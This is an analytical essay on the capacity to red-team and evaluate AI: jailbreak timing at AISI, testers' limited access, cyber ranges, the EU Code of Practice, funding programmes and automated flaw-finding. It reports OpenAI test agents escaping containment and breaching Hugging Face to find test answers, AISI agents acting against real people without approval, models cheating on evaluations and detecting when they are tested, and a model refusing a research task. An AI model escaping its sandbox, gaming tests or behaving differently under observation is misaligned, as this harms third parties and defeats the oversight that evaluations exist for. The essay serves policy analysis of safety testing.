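AISI's red team often measures a model's safeguards by how long an experienced attacker takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to comply with most of a set of harmful requests. Compliance alone doesn't show that the answers are correct, but AISI says its universal jailbreaks generally get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

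AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long it took to break the biological misuse safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. By publication, AISI had tested more than 30 models and found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tried to break.

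In May 2026 The Star reported that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The other times that AISI has published show why it would be a mistake to conclude from these three figures that safeguards improved fortyfold and then stopped improving. Some of the times in the table come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the red team.

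| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of harm | 10 minutes (other harmful content) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Within one model, the time testers need to break the safeguards varies thirtyfold with the kind of harm, almost as much as the celebrated gain between two models. Developers have put much of their effort into biology, and some filters cover nothing else. A subject is also easier to block when few honest users ask about it. Hacking is harder to block because security staff ask many of the same questions as criminals. Safeguards against hacking that take six hours to break could therefore be a better result than biology safeguards that take seven.

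The fortyfold figure also comes from comparing two different activities. The attacker broke the first model with a publicly known trick, and the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. For the second model, the attacker had to invent a new method. Much of the increase may have come from blocking known tricks. That is worth doing, since most people who misuse a model will look for a ready-made method. But this gain can happen only once. The next model will be compared with one that already blocks public tricks, so there is no reason to expect another fortyfold rise six months later.

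Luck also affects these figures, because each seems to come from a single search. Suppose a search has the same chance of succeeding every minute and takes seven hours on average. About a quarter of searches would end within two hours (1 − e^(−2/7) = 25%), and about a quarter would last more than ten (e^(−10/7) = 24%). Without repeated trials, a difference between six and seven hours could easily be due to chance.

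The attackers also change from test to test. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team has built more sophisticated attacks each time developers improved their defences. The Star's reporter watched four of the team's experts use a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An hour of expert time in 2026 produces far more attacks than it did in 2024, so models could have improved a lot even if the hours needed to break them stayed the same. AISI could distinguish better attack tools from better defences by attacking an old model again with its new tools, but no such comparison seems to be public.

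Expert time is more useful for comparing models when one team attacks them in the same month with the same tools. Those comparisons support AISI's view that developers' effort matters more for robustness than a model's general ability. AISI found that scores on the GPQA science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in the 2025 contest.

### Money and permission

In July 2026, outside testers told Axios that some of them now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the company limits how many requests it accepts, so they reach the limit before they can finish a thorough test. The tests also need more and more computing power.

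A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. Models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To build the test responsibly, Canal would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would become far less useful once the software's maker found and fixed it.

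A grant would solve Canal's problem, but only the developer can lift a limit on requests or move a release date. The two kinds of shortage are easy to confuse because both lead to a small, hurried test.

For a body like AISI, the computing itself is fairly cheap. The Decoder reports that one long run on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The total grows because testers need to cover many tasks and models and repeat their runs. AISI has also found that agents achieve more with more computing power, so a tester who stops early to save money will underestimate the model. An attack's success depends on computing power too, and although this is a separate effect, both put testers with smaller budgets at a disadvantage.

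Staff are a more serious expense. AISI pays its employees, apart from senior leaders, at most £145,000 a year, so it relies on people who will accept far less than AI companies offer for a few years of public service. Many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at those companies.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers face short windows, limited access and expensive tests because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". This explanation is convincing for time and access. It also raises a worry about independence, since a tester who publishes a damaging result might lose access to the next model. The explanation is less convincing for cost, because an unpublished flaw would cost testers just as much if the law required companies to admit them, unless the law also made companies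 pay.

If experts can break a model in seven hours, a few days is plenty of time to find one jailbreak. But a useful test has to cover several kinds of harm, and the developer then has to fix what the testers found and let them try again. Davies' team works this way with OpenAI and Anthropic. Testers who have only a few days may find vulnerabilities but have no time to check the fixes.

AISI can work quickly when a company cooperates. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

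### How tests wear out

Testers also have to replace tests that every model passes, because these can't distinguish between models. AISI's clearest examples are its cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an AI agent tries to break into. The ranges mainly measure a model's abilities rather than its safeguards, but AISI has to pay for tests of both.

The Last Ones is a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It is weakly defended, with a deliberate way in and nobody watching for intruders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. AISI concluded that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the strongest models from one another. The Decoder reports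 that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the institute's other range.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices, and it has no deliberate way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in 12 of 12 runs and its GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs, with a twelfth lost to an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

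Several conditions made the range easier than a real network. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and no security staff were watching or responding. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

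AISI also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The models still had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore better evidence that they can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the next version will test the two starting points separately.

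Even so, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since more computing power or better software around the model might have achieved more. The models had to devise their own experiments and tools, something AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Irregular, another outside tester, was more cautious about the older of the two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened".

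GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the Zero Energy range and its successors succeeded every time, so the range never produced the intermediate scores that show how fast models are improving. AISI can still use it to rank the two Astra models by the time and money they need. A typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. But once most new models succeed every time, AISI will need another range, which may take months to build.

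The same test shows why permission matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before its release. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take nearly eight days in sequence, so AISI must have run several at once. A tester with one shared, limited connection could not have finished in four days, even though all twelve runs together cost only about $2,000.

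Tests of safeguards become outdated differently. Old attacks go out of date, but testers keep the same goal and only need to find another way to reach it. Such a test can stay informative as long as someone can invent new attacks, so it depends much more on skilled people or good automated attackers than on new test environments.

Models' own behaviour can also make test results unreliable. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Chan told Axios that models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, so testers can't be sure that a model would behave the same way in ordinary use.

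### Keeping a test contained

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's tests and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws. It ran in an isolated environment, but the agents could fetch software packages through an internal service. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that its public products use, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

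OpenAI's technical report describes several missed chances to prevent the breach. In late June, agents took control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call team decided it did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted this decision. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the service fail. OpenAI then found the intrusion, closed the gaps it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

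The next day, agents used another unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

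OpenAI (2026) said that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and there is no sign that they had any larger aim. This is only slightly reassuring, because a test of hacking ability gives a model a reason to hack, and measuring its full ability means removing the protections that would normally restrain it. Testing a more capable model is more useful, but its escape would also be more dangerous.

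Outside testers face the same problem. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained action against real people and organisations without its approval. In an earlier experiment, an agent inside AISI's isolated test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. AISI tightened its security in the autumn and ran the whole Zero Energy test without internet access.

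Such precautions make testing slower and less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less capable than it is. OpenAI tightened its controls after the breach and accepted that this would slow its research. A small testing company would have far less money for the same protection, and some clients may not see the need for it. When Canal mentioned that unpublished flaws are hard to obtain, one leading AI company replied that its model could simply search for new ones on the open internet.

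Containment matters most when the model can act, as in cyber tests and any attempt to jailbreak an agent with real tools. Jailbreaking a chat model requires less protection because the result is text that the tester can store securely.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

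Under the Code's safety chapter, developers should use outside evaluators as well as their own, and both should have adequate resources. The table compares these requirements with testers' accounts.

| Resource | What the Code asks for | What testers describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse a test; at least 20 working days is adequate for most | Days for some testers (Axios) |
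| Staff | Enough people, with technical skill and knowledge of the danger in question, shown for example by a doctorate or three years' relevant experience | About 100 employees at AISI, on far lower pay than companies offer (The Star) |
| Access | Where appropriate, the model's internal workings and hidden reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards | Safeguards off for AISI's cyber tests; often one shared, limited connection for others (Axios) |
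| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model, relevant training data and earlier test results, as appropriate | Nothing about how leading models are trained, even for AISI (The Star) |
| Computing power | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | Limits that testers reach before they finish (Axios) |

Practice falls well short of the Code for the testers who spoke to Axios. Some had less than a week, while the Code gives 20 working days, or four weeks, as an example of adequate time. This does not prove that any signatory has broken its commitments, because the 20 days are not a fixed minimum and Axios did not say which companies or models the testers meant. A developer could also give one evaluator everything the Code specifies and everyone else a few days on a shared connection, since the Code does not entitle every outside tester to the same treatment.

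It also has exceptions. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception could matter a good deal if qualified testers remain scarce, because the shortage would then be a lawful reason for less testing.

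Attackers keep working after a model is released, and the Code has provisions for this. Under its terms, developers should give some outside evaluators free access to released models, including a version with few safeguards, and should not retaliate against those who test and publish responsibly. This could help with the problem of short testing windows, although any flaw found after release is already in a model the public can use.

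### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reason to be careful with a model that has few safeguards, because a thief or a careless tester could do serious harm with it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model that had caused most of the damage. The company offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security users, and monitors what they do. AISI's incident also gives developers reason to ask whether an outside tester can contain a model that the developers have struggled to contain themselves.

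Companies also limit testers' access to protect commercial secrets. An unreleased model and its training methods are among the most valuable of these, and testers often come from rival companies. AISI has recruited from OpenAI and Google. One of its founders, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake when he joined to avoid a conflict of interest. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules reduce the problem, but a company can't check what a former tester remembers.

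These concerns justify vetting testers, inspecting their security and perhaps making them work on the developer's premises. But they don't explain why a vetted tester should get so few requests to a model that millions of people will be able to use the following week. Competition is a more likely explanation. Each week of testing gives rivals more time to release first, and computing power used for testing can't serve customers. A minimum testing period for all developers would remove much of that disadvantage, but it would delay useful products and sometimes safer ones.

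Such a period might also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the main barrier to harm, because a dangerous model could do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, because it involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release, which no pre-release test would have covered. Testing during training would also spread the work over months instead of days. But outsiders would need access to unfinished models, which developers have the strongest reasons to protect.

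## Programmes to train and equip researchers

Most university researchers get no access to unreleased AI models, whereas independent testers get a few days. Few universities can pay for computing on the scale that AI companies use. Two programmes that began in the summer of 2026 offer university researchers money, and one also offers computing power.

### What AI Forge offers

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026 with the National Science Foundation, which funds university science. CAISI works closely with them. In *AI Forge*, the report that sets out the programme's research problems, DARPA argues that armed forces need AI that stays secure under attack and predictable when lives depend on it. Companies see no quick profit in this, so the problems remain "underfunded and under-explored". DARPA doesn't estimate how many more researchers are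 needed.

Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, gave a second reason at DARPA's launch of *AI Forge* (2026). AI companies have the large models and computing power, while universities have the long-term research and the students, so work that needs both is difficult to do in either place.

The programme pays university teams for projects of up to a year. DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) mentioned $750,000 to $3 million or more per project and "several" awards a year. The first round had a limit of $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the programme's website. The programme funds computing separately, with no fixed ceiling. Teams estimate the cloud computing or model credits they need and leave the cost out of their main budget.

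Computing power could matter more than the salaries. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours. A newer H100 does perhaps two or three times as much work per hour and rents for about $2.50 an hour, so a search of that size would cost an outsider about $600,000 to $900,000, more than most university grants would cover.

The programme is small compared with the interest in it. By late August, after the first round had closed, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. If "several" awards means ten a year, about one institution in thirteen will win one. Each university can submit only one proposal per round, on one of 15 research problems. Only five of these concern security against attackers, and the rest concern understanding how models reach their decisions and keeping them under control.

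Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part, but each needs approval before the team presents its proposal. This is understandable for a defence programme, but it prevents some capable people from leading projects, as many of the field's graduate students at American universities come from abroad.

DARPA plans to revise the research problems every six months and to invite proposals about as often. This is fast for a government programme but slow compared with progress in AI. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on AISI's hardest cyber range, and two successors had solved it within five months of Sol's release. A team that spends a year on a defence may end up with one designed for models that are no longer in use. A year-long project is also much shorter than a doctorate, so a student who joins one will need other funding to finish the degree.

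### The problems in its robustness strand

AI Forge's security problems go well beyond jailbreaks and prompt injection.

| Problem | What could go wrong | What DARPA wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted training data | A few planted files give a model a hidden flaw that appears only in certain situations | Limits on how far suspect data can influence a model, and tests that reveal the flaw even if nobody finds the files |
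| Attackers that adapt | Another AI system probes the target thousands of times a second | Defences that notice the probing and make attacks more expensive without making the system useless |
| Groups of agents | One hijacked agent deceives the rest | Rules for cooperation that isolate it and let the others finish the job |
| Systems that keep learning | An attacker slowly corrupts the stream of new data | Ways to tell hostile data from ordinary change, and to remove its effects |
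| Measurement | Officials can't rely on test results when they decide whether to use a system | Common measures and repeatable tests against adaptive attacks |

GPT-Red, Claudini and the public competitions mostly attack a finished model through its inputs. They reveal little about planted training data or systems that change as they learn, so university teams could contribute most in those areas. The second problem's goal of making attacks expensive is sensible because it is more achievable than making them impossible. The fifth problem may be the most useful to work on, because weak attacks and bad judges have often produced misleading success rates.

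### Microsoft's smaller gifts

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance on 27 July 2026. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing now requires. Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on how they use it. It is also building a network of specialists who can join its own red-teaming when a test needs, for example, a particular language.

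Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports that one of the gifts, worth $25,000, went to Tseng's laboratory at the University of Washington. If the other 17 were the same size, all 18 would total $450,000, less than a third of what one AI Forge project could receive. At $2.50 an hour, $25,000 would buy 10,000 hours on an H100, less than 5% of the computing used in OpenAI's jailbreak search.

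Microsoft's gifts won't let a laboratory compete with an AI company on computing power, but they could pay for work that needs little of it, such as testing how a model's safeguards hold up in a language its developer's staff don't speak. Microsoft also lets researchers choose their subjects, whereas AI Forge teams have to work on subjects from DARPA's list.

Neither programme mainly trains newcomers. Microsoft chose people who already work on these questions, and Tseng had contributed to the company's AI safety work as a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research. AI Forge can pay for students and postdoctoral researchers, but each project needs an experienced leader who spends at least a fifth of their time on it. Public competitions probably find more people who were previously unknown in the field.

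### How many people work on this?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of AI security researchers. The cybersecurity industry's large vacancy figures don't help, because most of those jobs involve protecting ordinary networks and software. Estimates of the number of red-teamers vary widely depending on who is counted. Gray Swan's online community has thousands of members, but about 50 people did most of the work in its late-2025 contest.

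The most useful estimate covers a neighbouring field. Abbey Chaver, who works for the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, looked at people who secure the infrastructure around AI models in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*. She picked out five neglected problems:

- keeping model weights secret and free from tampering
- controlling who may use a powerful model
- verifying what large computing centres are being used for
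- using AI workers that nobody fully trusts
- preventing, detecting and stopping AI systems that run outside their developer's control

She estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on these problems with extreme risks in mind, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full time. Her estimate was one to five people for the last problem and, by comparison, 150 to 200 for protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids.

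Chaver listed organisations and estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects. She calls the investigation relatively shallow and says she probably missed independent and unpublished work. She also left out research that depends heavily on machine learning, so her figures don't measure how many people work on adversarial training, for example.

### Is red-teaming short of people?

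Chaver thinks red-teaming is important but already fairly well supplied with money, talent and attention, so she recommends that people with security skills work on the infrastructure problems instead. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July supports her case, because people who build and monitor secure test environments might have prevented it, while more jailbreak experts would not have.

Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson, by contrast, sees a shortage of red-teamers. Microsoft now also describes outside expertise as essential in many cases. Both have an interest in saying so, because Gray Swan sells testing and Microsoft was announcing a programme to recruit testers.

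Both views may be right. Chaver is comparing fields to decide where one more person would do the most good, and red-teaming can be better staffed than neighbouring fields but still too small for the number of agents in use. The shortage may also be of particular skills. Many people can persuade a chatbot to misbehave, but far fewer can test an agent's permissions in a hospital's computer system or judge whether a defence was tested properly.

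The shortage Chaver describes will be hard to fix quickly through training programmes. She says the field most needs mid-career security engineers with experience at AI companies, large cloud providers or national security agencies, and people who know the hardware and software that models run on. A graduate student can't become either in a year. She considers academic security researchers helpful but sometimes hard to fit into projects that companies will adopt. AI Forge may reduce that problem by bringing universities and companies into one forum. Its list of problems includes secure containment for agents, which is close to the end of her shortlist.

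### An AI model that designs better experiments

The demand for researchers also depends on how much of their work machines can do. Coding agents already write attack algorithms, though they rely heavily on earlier human methods. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the ability to decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, a skill that many researchers expected machines to take longer to acquire.

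Twenty AI models and 24 human experts were tested on the same eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models and experts only described experiments. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the programs, ran them on one H100 chip and reported the results. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best expert attempt became the standard for comparison.

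The main measure is how much chip time the model and the human expert each need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, so a result that took the expert 23 hours of chip time would take the model about 10. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, and the expert's pay accounts for most of the difference.

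On this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months. Models are therefore improving faster at reaching a good answer quickly than at finding an excellent one.

### How far this resembles security research

The test included a problem on training models to resist adversarial prompts, but Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't learn the answers. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight problems. It is unclear whether that was the one on adversarial prompts, but refusals often hinder security research.

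The search for attacks resembles these problems quite closely, because a program can score an attempt within minutes and the next experiment can build on the result, as in Claudini. Defence is different, because a method that scores well may still fail against the next attacker.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the scoring method on four of the problems, which is closer to how research usually works. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts could see the scoring method, so the models might compare better with people who could not. Still, the models evidently do better with a clear score, which people have to provide. Each problem took about 30 hours on average to design and build.

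The models were worse than the experts at recognising when a result was due to luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This would be a serious weakness in security research, where an attack that works once may never work again and a defence can look better by chance.

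Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI models' final submissions, and none contained a genuinely new component. None of the human submissions did either. Of these, 72% combined published methods and another 20% tuned existing ones. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so the test can't show whether people still have an advantage in originality.

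It also leaves out the choice of what to study. Anthropic tests this separately with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, where the task is to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers would agree with the answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest effort, compared with 50% for guessing. Automation seems to have gone furthest in writing code and running a sequence of experiments towards a clear goal. People are still better at choosing the goal and at doubting a good result, though neither advantage is likely to be permanent.

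### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Automated discovery of security flaws in ordinary software has already increased greatly. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers.

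After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also gives figures for each stage of the open-source work up to 22 May.

| Stage | High or critical flaws |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
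| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 75 |

The model was right about nine times in ten that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of many. The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked first, because certain maintainers asked for them immediately. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to write patches. Patches for serious flaws took two weeks on average.

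Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and fixing vulnerabilities had replaced finding them as the constraint. The low number of patches in May was weak evidence for this, because maintainers usually get 90 days to patch and the project was only weeks old. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the data suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

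The later figures are more convincing. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May and knew of patches for 97, according to a copy of its dashboard posted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, it reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500, although the share with a patch doubled to 12%.

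Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number of patches is probably higher. Some reports were also mistaken. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixed flaws and 245 withdrawn ones on Anthropic's public list, as described in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, which Garrity couldn't reconcile with the 202 fixed flaws on the list.

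Garrity also calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of 26,153 findings. This makes the project look worse than it was, because the total appears to be what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, which include every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but Anthropic's own account agrees with his main point that human review limits how fast the reports go out.

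Delay can waste the effort of checking and reporting a flaw, even if no attacker finds it first. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

Repair went much faster where organisations were fixing their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The worst delays thus came where a company with a powerful model sent reports to volunteers with limited time. Like Mozilla, AI developers own what they need to repair, but a model is much harder to repair than a browser.

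### Why a flaw in a model is harder to fix

If a calendar program crashes when someone enters 30 February, a programmer can find the line that fails to check the date, correct it, and enter the same date again to see whether the program still crashes. Existing tests will usually show whether the change broke anything else.

If the homework assistant gives finished answers to a pupil who asks for a play, the behaviour comes from billions of numbers that also help the model write plays and explain algebra, not from a single line of code. DARPA describes many AI failures as "failures of intent", in which training rewarded something slightly different from what people wanted or the model applied a lesson wrongly in a new situation. The developer can train the assistant to refuse such requests, but must also teach it to distinguish them from requests for help with writing plays, which it should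 still answer.

Checking the repair takes far more work too, because the same request can get different answers. To be 95% confident that an attack now works less often than some rate p, a tester needs n attempts without a success, where n is large enough that an attack with rate p would fail every time with a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of one in 10,000, that means about 30,000 attempts without a single success. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, someone also has to read about 30 false alarms. Even then, the result covers only that wording of the attack, and a pupil could ask for a film script instead.

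The repair may also weaken the model against other attacks, as happened with Qwen3-4B. After each change, a developer therefore has to retest the model against old attacks and other kinds of attack, and recheck its ordinary abilities. Software can do most of the retesting, but people still have to decide which failures matter and whether the tests would catch them.

AI developers have some advantages over the maintainers of ordinary software. A company that hosts its model can give every user the repaired version at once, while a browser patch protects only people who install it. The company can also block a known attack with a filter while it works on the model, or remove an agent's permission to take the harmful action.
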